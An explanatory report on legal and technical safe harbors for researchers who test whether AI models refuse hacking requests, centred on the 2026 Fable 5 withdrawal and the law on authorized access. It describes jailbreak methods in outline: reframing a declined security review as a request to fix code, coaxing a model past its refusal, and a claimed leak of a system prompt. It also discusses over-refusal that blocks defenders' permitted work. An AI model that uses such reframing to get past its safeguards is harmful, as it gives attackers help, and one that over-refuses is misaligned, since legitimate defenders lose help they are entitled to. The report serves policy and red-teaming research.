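# Safe harbors for researchers who test whether AI models refuse hacking requests

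## Why outsiders test whether AI models refuse hacking requests

AI models that can write software can also help people attack it. The companies that develop the leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore build them to refuse many requests for help with breaking into computers, either by training the model to decline or by adding a separate filter that blocks the request. These refusals sometimes fail, and outside academics, freelance security researchers and occasionally government auditors look for the failures. Their testing may breach the developer's terms of use, and they may lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects a person from stated penalties if that person meets stated conditions. Software security has had safe harbors for years, and in 2024 AI researchers began asking for their own.

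Developers want AI models to refuse hacking requests because attackers could use the help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were already using AI in their operations, though they couldn't establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. They cite a developer's November 2025 report of an intruder who used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort involved. Models have since become much better at this work. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, for the general public, with far stronger safeguards. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because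 Fable 5 has the same underlying model, refusals are most of what keeps the general public from using those abilities.

### Two layers of refusal

A model refuses requests partly because of its training. After the model has learned from a huge body of text, developers fine-tune it on demonstrations and human ratings so that it produces more of the answers people rate highly. They also write their own trick requests and train the model to handle them properly. The resulting habits are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

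The rest comes from safeguard classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers can adjust how strict a classifier is. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block any request that didn't look very clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. The company calls this zone the safety margin and accepted that it would frustrate people with legitimate work to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the same pairing of training against clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, with automated monitors that check for suspicious activity.

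Figures from August 2026 show how separate the layers are. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a set of sensitive requests, including ones for chained exploits and ways around log-in checks. With the classifiers on, the model completed 1.5 percent of them. For vetted users, who get access without those filters, it completed 2.0 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security work, completed 95 percent. On these requests, at least, the change in training had a far larger effect than removing the filters.

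Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a tester who gets no answer may not know whether a filter blocked the request, the model declined it, or the website cut the reply short. The difference affects comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a benchmark that includes requests for offensive hacking, tested proprietary models through the developers' own services and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without classifiers. This fairly imitates what an attacker would encounter in each case, but a low score for an open-weight model reflects only its training.

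### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Someone might ask a model for a proof of concept, a short program that shows a known software flaw can be exploited. A company's security team might run the program against its own server, install the patch, then run it again to check that it fails. An attacker would run it against other people's unpatched servers. The two requests can match word for word. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), which covered the US government's dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5, noted that security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and fix flaws.

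*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own models responded to a request to exploit a publicly documented flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 made the request, either a filter flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declined to write the exploit and offered something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For users OpenAI had vetted, GPT-5.5 provided the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live internet address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of partners, did so.

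Many computer security requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer would help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic sorts these requests by how much each side benefits. It prohibits help with ransomware and similar work, where attackers gain far more than defenders, and tries to avoid restricting plainly benign work, such as fixing a flaw that someone has already identified. It divides the requests in between into low-risk and high-risk dual use, and puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Anthropic wrote that legitimate work in that group differs from harmful work in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", where authorization means permission to use a computer system. A model has no good way to verify that permission from a chat, since an attacker can claim it as easily as a defender can.

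Refusing too many requests also does harm. Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine that responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident there. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem a dilemma for policymakers, because defensive tools use many of the same methods as offensive ones. Artificial Analysis therefore scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score.

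### Refusal failures and jailbreaks

A refusal failure occurs when a model gives help that its developer meant it to refuse. Sometimes this happens without any trickery, because a classifier misses a dangerous request and the model answers it. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that causes a refusal failure. Many jailbreaks produce only one specific kind of answer. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a forbidden area, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for each step of a break-in.

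Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also wrote that someone would probably find one eventually, and that it suspected no developer could currently make a model fully resistant. If that's right, people will keep finding refusal failures, and it matters a lot who finds them first.

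### Three activities that people confuse

Talk of "hacking AI" lumps together activities with quite different targets.

To study when a model refuses, a tester sends it requests, often through an ordinary account, and records which ones it answers. The test need not involve a third party's computer, and the tester wants the answers only to judge whether the model should have given them.

Using a model to test someone else's software is different because the model is then a tool, much like a scanner, and the software owner's permission matters most. Anthropic's mid-2026 usage policy allowed security research on systems that the researcher owned, had permission to test, or could reach through an authorized bug bounty (a program that pays for reports of flaws). A new version took effect on November 12, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, it adds a verification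 program for dual-use research. OpenAI likewise restricts users of Daybreak, its program for vetted defenders, to lawful and authorized security work. State lawmakers have mostly not addressed this activity. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US bills on frontier AI and found that none included a safe harbor for model-assisted research.

Breaking into the developer's own systems means attacking its accounts, servers or customer records. This is conventional computer security with an AI company as the target. AI companies' early promises to researchers mostly covered this kind of work.

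Permission for one of these activities doesn't extend to another. OpenAI's vetted users may get exploits for their own servers, but they are still bound by the same usage policies and terms. A bounty for finding a way into other people's accounts doesn't cover getting a chatbot to write ransomware. The activities can overlap, though, because a tester who wants to know whether a model's exploit works has to run it on something. The safe choice is the tester's own machine.

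### What outsiders add and what they risk

Developers test their own models and invite others to help. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations. Uninvited testers can also help by finding more of the failures that developers need to fix. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and that attackers keep producing new ones. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Longpre and colleagues add that a company's safety team may be too small and not diverse enough to anticipate how people around the world will use a product. Outside researchers showed, for example, that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data.

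A developer could answer those points by hiring more testers, but they wouldn't be independent, because a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) observes that neither government nor independent researchers can check what companies report from internal testing, because the companies don't release evaluations that others could repeat. This need for independence seems the strongest of the arguments for outside testing. Developers do have reason to be cautious, because a careful tester and a real attacker can look identical in the logs, and Longpre and colleagues accept that strict terms deter malicious users.

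When Longpre and colleagues reviewed the leading AI companies' terms of service, the terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws, and a breach could lead to legal action. In a blog post accompanying the paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named two US laws that a company might use against researchers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around digital locks.

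Losing the account is the more common risk, and it may be the worse one for a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. Automated defenses can suspend accounts without any ill will. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI told users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex that they could regain it by joining the vetted program, and said it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. Official investigators meet the same defenses. When GAO, the US Congress's audit office, covertly tested four chatbots for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its prompts triggered safeguards that included account suspension.

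Researchers also face limits on publishing. Software researchers customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed or customary delay. For cases where a model fails to refuse a request, Longpre and colleagues found no settled norm on whether to warn the company first, or whether to release the findings, the method or the prompts. Some researchers shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussion among the team and their colleagues, so it shows that the worry exists but not how common it is.

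### Five forms of protection

A legal safe harbor protects a researcher from lawsuits or prosecution. A technical safe harbor protects against account suspension or other loss of access. A tester may well need both, since a company can promise never to sue and close the account anyway. Protection comes in five forms, which differ in who grants it and whom it binds:

- A regulator can make an exemption, using a power that a statute gives it to lift a ban for a described activity. American security researchers asked for and won one from Section 1201.
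- A legislature can write a defense into the statute itself, for an accused researcher to raise in court.
- Prosecutors can adopt a policy of not bringing charges. That leaves companies free to sue, and the prosecutors can change their minds.
- A company can promise not to sue or suspend people who keep to its published rules. The promise binds nobody else, although permission from a system's owner does make it harder for anyone to argue that the access was unauthorized.
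- A company can give individual authorization, approving a named person or organization for described work, as OpenAI does through Daybreak.

Individual authorization depends on pre-approval, which means researchers must be vetted before they receive access or protection. The other forms can protect researchers after the fact, without prior permission, depending on how they did the research. The usual standard is good-faith research, which is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The exact standard differs between laws.

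### From software security to AI

Safe harbors grew out of a long dispute between people who find software flaws and the companies whose software has them. Some companies responded to academics' findings with legal threats and lawsuits, and they had many legal grounds for doing so. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says a clear promise from the system's owner is needed because anti-hacking laws are outdated and overly broad. Many organizations began publishing vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out what outside testers may do and how to report what they find.

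In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The same year HackerOne introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard promise that organizations can adopt. The current text excludes some research, such as research done for extortion.

Safe harbors were first developed for ordinary security flaws, and a chatbot that writes malware on request doesn't obviously have one, since nobody has bypassed a log-in or accessed anyone else's data. In July 2023, several AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI judged more than a year later that they had followed through unevenly. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, asking AI developers for a legal and a technical safe harbor. That June, Klyman, Kapoor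 and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to offer protection for security research but had not done so for AI safety research. HackerOne released a safe harbor for AI testing on January 20, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026), which builds on the 2022 software version, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

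## What counts as a refusal failure

A rule that protects people who look for refusal failures needs a workable definition of one. The definition used so far is a case in which a model gives help that its developer meant it to refuse, but this can be hard to apply. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a finding that several well-informed people didn't think was a failure.

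### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the model's safeguards and found a way past them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on interviews with people on various sides, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. He did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, not just Anthropic's.

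On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. The department was using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. American export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

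Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safeguard classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behavior described in Amazon's report.

Accounts differ on how the warning reached the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy mentioning the finding more or less in passing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Both accounts could be true, though the Axios version makes the warning look much more deliberate. In *‘Fix this code’* (2026), also in Fortune,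 Kahn wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had decided to test the model. Amazon says it doesn't comment on such conversations with governments.

The accounts of Friday differ more sharply. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic was given a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Most of these sources are anonymous, and each side's account makes that side look reasonable.

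The force of the government's response isn't a good guide to how bad the jailbreak was, because the jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The administration and Anthropic had also fallen out over a Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied any connection.

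### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, has given the fullest public description of the test. Anthropic privately showed her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written for Luta Security, the company she founded, she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

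By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older and less capable Anthropic model) open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then did some manual work to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

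Anthropic describes one part of this differently, saying that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns likewise told Axios that the worry was proofs of concept. A proof of concept can also be used to test a patch, so Moussouris and Amazon may well be describing the same code, though "patch test" and "exploit demonstration" would sound very different to a Treasury Secretary.

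The researchers already knew where the flaws were, so they could check whether the model had found them. But this also meant the test couldn't show whether Fable 5 would find flaws that nobody knew about, which is the ability that made people nervous about Mythos.

### The dispute, claim by claim

Getting from Amazon's result to the withdrawal of the model takes roughly five claims:

1. Fable 5 gave help that Anthropic meant it to refuse.
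2. That help would be useful to an attacker.
3. An attacker couldn't easily have got it elsewhere.
4. Anthropic could block it without hurting defenders more than attackers.
5. A failure of this kind justifies taking the model away from everyone.

**Did Anthropic mean Fable 5 to refuse?** Moussouris says there was no bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view a model that helps them is working properly. This is a good argument that the help was ordinary, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic meant Fable 5 to give it, and Fable 5 had just declined to look for security problems in the same code.

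Anthropic says the behavior was a borderline case, inside the safety margin that its classifiers block as a precaution. With a margin like this, "meant to refuse" is ambiguous, because the developer intends the classifier to block the request but doesn't think the answer would do much harm.

Anthropic published a list of blocked and permitted uses after the model's return, but the list doesn't settle whether Amazon found a refusal failure, because the finding falls into three of its categories. The list treats patches as benign. It treats searching for flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, although the classifiers still block a large fraction of such requests. Any automatic writing of exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it. By this list, the patches alone weren't a refusal failure, but the exploit demonstration looks like one if it amounted to a working exploit.

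Hardly anyone denies that the help could be useful to an attacker. Kahn points out that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and one of the loudest critics of the controls, accepts that a proof of concept can give attackers a blueprint.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos disagreed about how much it would help. He said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers) and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

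**Could an attacker have got it elsewhere?** Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but others can easily check the claim, and Stamos and his allies said the same thing about the underlying abilities.

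This is strong evidence about what was in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. If Haiku can handle every flaw in a test, the test can't distinguish Haiku from Mythos or show whether the same approach would have worked on harder problems. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. On that reasoning, any hole in the safeguards was worrying because of the ability behind them, regardless of what came through it first.

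That worry is reasonable. Anthropic answers that the hole led only into the safety margin, and the later evidence mostly supports this. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. In July the safety organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so this result doesn't settle how strong the June version was.

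**Could Anthropic block the technique without making the model much less useful?** In her Luta Security post, Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, so a fix was possible if that means stopping this one technique. But she was right that it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for the increase.

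The remedy is also odd. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. The user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. That's fine if the help was harmless, but then it's hard to see why blocking it was urgent.

**Did it justify withdrawing the model?** Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access upon learning of it. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think is currently impossible.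 No current model could meet that standard, so applying it to one company would be arbitrary.

The evidence best fits the reading that Amazon found a small refusal failure, that the failure gave attackers little or nothing new, and that the response was out of proportion. These are separate claims, but many of the people arguing in June treated them as one question, so defending the model meant denying that it had failed.

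### The open letter

On June 14, Stamos and other security professionals published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former chief security officers, and the total reached nearly 150 a little later. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to recognize insecure code, and that nobody should treat this as an offensive ability.

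They also said that any future regulation of models, which not all of them wanted, should be based on scientific evaluations with input from industry and academia, come from a democratic rule-making process, give developers time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

The letter is good evidence about how defenders use these models but poor evidence about what Amazon found. Moussouris, who signed it, said her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's paper, although Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

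Two of the letter's claims also weaken each other. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. If weaker models do the job nearly as well, defenders lost little during those weeks; if they don't, attackers stood to gain something from a jailbroken Fable 5. A modest edge may matter more to defenders, who have thousands of flaws to fix, but the signatories didn't argue this. Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security startup Embroidery, similarly complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the controls, criticized some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

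### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute, there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

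Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models give the same help | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works across many tasks and targets |
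| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how public or easy the technique is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it because one particular output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer has no foreseeable fix, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

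Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in software that a huge number of websites relied on. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Someone who gets a model to do the same thing today gains nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw, so the finding scores CJS-0.

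Two invented cases show how the scoring works. In the first, a tester finds a wording that makes a model write a proof of concept for one old flaw in a photo-gallery plug-in, and posts the wording online. It works on the first try, so it would score high on ease and discoverability, but zero on breadth. Because free scanners already include a working test for the flaw, capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. In the second case, the flaw is a new one in software that millions of servers run, and no other tool could find it. Capability gain could then reach 4, the maximum. Breadth would still be zero, but the assessor could raise the final level because of that single output.

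In the other case, a technique gets a model to find unknown flaws, write exploits for them and spread through a victim's network. The model's work is expert-level, the technique succeeds on the first try against almost any target, and somebody has posted it on a public forum. This universal jailbreak gets full marks on all four criteria, so it must be CJS-4.

Suppose the finder spent months on the technique and told only the developer. Discoverability drops to zero and lowers the total score, even though the model is just as vulnerable as before. That is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, but it means the score measures the finder's behavior as well as the model's.

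### Can developers write a neutral standard?

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has taken feedback from the government. It started this work after it lost its best product for over two weeks because of a finding that would rank at or near the bottom of the scale. In Anthropic's own comparison tests, Amazon's technique gave attackers no capability gain, which makes it CJS-0.

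Most of the criteria are still ones a sensible outsider would pick, and the problem is mostly who applies them. Governments need something of the kind if they're going to act on jailbreak reports. Software security has long had a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on two decades of experience with it to assess Anthropic's proposal.

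Capability gain matters most in assessing a refusal failure, and it depends on the comparison the assessor chooses. Anthropic's draft compares against publicly deployed resources, which could be read to include or exclude a rival's model that somebody has already jailbroken. FAR.AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were cheap to jailbreak. If their output counts as already available, one developer's poor safeguards make everyone else's failures look milder, and the industry's scores could improve while attackers get more help.

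Outside testers already complain about developers judging their own failures. Adam Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to findings but contest how severe they are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so a researcher with no contacts can probably expect less. The Fable 5 episode makes the conflict of interest worse, because a developer that might lose a product over a jailbreak has a strong reason to call it minor. The rule against lowering a score helps a little, but a developer can still score the criteria low to begin with.

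The same findings would rank differently on other scales. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, gives each topic a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produces, and combines this with how widely a technique works and how easily attackers can redirect it. Its topics include nerve agents, fentanyl and the text of Harry Potter, but not hacking. A model that recited a well-known recipe in full could score high on 0DIN's content measure, because the model broke its rules, and zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale, because an attacker would be no better off.

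*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A wider membership dilutes any one company's influence, but all the members have an interest in low scores. An independent scorer would therefore do more to make the rating neutral than adding more drafters would.

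### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Another finding had been disputed before Amazon's. Shortly after Fable 5 launched on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

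The company gave several reasons. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly all such models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that anyone could look up. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content out of the model.

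Whether Anthropic was right depends heavily on how a refusal failure is defined. If a refusal includes a model's trained habit of declining, then talking the model out of it is a refusal failure, provided that Anthropic wanted it to decline. Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrower test, under which a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The company later used the term more broadly. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, it recognized "minor" jailbreaks that reach nothing dangerous, and the severity scale includes jailbreaks with no capability gain, at CJS-0. By those standards, at least some of what Pliny posted might still have been a jailbreak, though an unimportant one. The leaked prompt wouldn't matter either way, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

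Outsiders can't easily check the claim that some answers came from another model. Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester could plausibly mistake one model's answer for the other's. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and can look up what happened, but someone who sees only a screenshot can't. Some experts weren't persuaded by the company's denials, so the disagreement isn't just between Anthropic and an anonymous prankster. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had fallen within days.

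### Should protection depend on the finding?

It would be a poor rule for a developer to offer a safe harbor only to people who find a real refusal failure. The rule would have some appeal, since the developer would be protecting people who had given it something useful.

Nobody can tell beforehand whether a test will qualify. A tester can't identify a real failure without knowing what the developer meant to block, and Anthropic published its detailed list only after the June dispute. Under the stricter definitions, the tester also has to know what every other widely available model can do. Anthropic, Amazon and the government had far better access than a graduate student would have, and they still spent about two weeks reviewing one report.

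A rule based on results would also leave out testers who find no failures. FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5's safeguards held is useful, and its testers had to attack the model to learn it. The same rule could cover an attacker who discovers a universal jailbreak, since that is clearly a failure.

Worse, protecting researchers from lawsuits only when their results are severe would encourage more dangerous tests. Amazon's researchers cautiously used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, which made it easy for critics to say that the result gave attackers nothing new. To prove a capability gain, the researchers would have had to get the model to find unknown flaws in real software, and perhaps to write working exploits for those flaws.

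Developers reasonably worry that a broad promise would protect people who pester a model for fun and post the screenshots. They can address this by setting conditions on conduct, such as what testers do with the answers and whose computers they access. The safe harbor should therefore protect testing whether a model refuses, whatever the result. Severity can still determine how much a bounty pays or how fast the developer must respond, and the two sides can dispute the score without putting the researcher's account at risk.

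## How anti-hacking law and terms of use apply to testing a model

The main legal question is whose computers a tester reaches. Testing whether a model refuses hacking requests always involves the machine the model runs on, which usually belongs to the developer. It may also involve outside machines if the model can browse the web or run programs. A developer can give permission to use its own servers but not anyone else's. The main US law on such permission is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The developer's terms of use are a separate matter because they form a contract, which a tester can break without committing a crime.

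### Authorization and the question of gates

The part of the CFAA most likely to matter here makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The first covers people with no permission to use the computer, and the second covers people who have permission but use it to get information in the computer that they aren't entitled to. A first offense usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain, which might conceivably include a bounty. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

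For decades, courts disagreed about whether people lost their authorization to use a computer by breaking its owner's rules. The Supreme Court mostly settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His log-in was valid, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

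The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The majority held, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so using it for a bad reason did not exceed his authorized access. Justice Barrett, who wrote the opinion, called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter the system or the relevant part of it.

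A password screen is clearly a gate. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that Barrett left open whether only technical barriers qualify. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work she cited five times, had urged the Court to count only technical barriers. If written rules can also be gates, a company could still put part of its service off-limits with a sentence in its terms.

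A federal trial court had already considered such rules in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Christian Sandvig and other academics wanted to create fake job-seeker and employer accounts to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The websites' terms banned false information, so the researchers, fearing prosecution, sued the government. In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms isn't by itself a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that treating it as one would in effect let private companies write criminal law, in long documents that few customers read. Since the planned research was legal, he dismissed the case as moot.

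*Sandvig* is probably the closest precedent for testing AI models, because it involved ordinary accounts, an honest research purpose and a method that the hiring websites had banned. But it is a trial court's ruling, which doesn't bind other courts. It is also a weaker precedent for jailbreaks, because AI developers try to withhold the answers that a jailbreak produces, while the hiring websites hadn't tried to withhold the search results that the researchers wanted to see.

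### A refusal failure on an ordinary account

Suppose a tester pays for a normal subscription, asks a model to write exploits, varies the wording until one request gets through, and saves the answer. The model has no tools and contacts no other computer. A prosecutor would need to prove four things:

1. The tester intentionally accessed a computer. This is easy, since the tester logged in and typed the requests.
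2. It was a "protected computer". The term covers practically any machine connected to the internet, so the developer's servers qualify.
3. The tester obtained information. Reading the answer is probably enough.
4. The tester had no authorization, or exceeded it. This is doubtful, and a court would most likely find that the prosecutor had failed to prove it.

The developer sold the tester the account, so a prosecutor would struggle to argue that the tester had no authorization at all. The prosecutor would instead have to argue that the tester exceeded that authorization, and that the model's refusal was a barrier to access.

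Researchers generally prefer Kerr's view that only bypassing a technical barrier counts as hacking, because it makes the terms of use irrelevant to the crime. But a safeguard classifier is a technical barrier, and a jailbreak gets around it, so jailbreaking a model could still violate anti-hacking law under his view.

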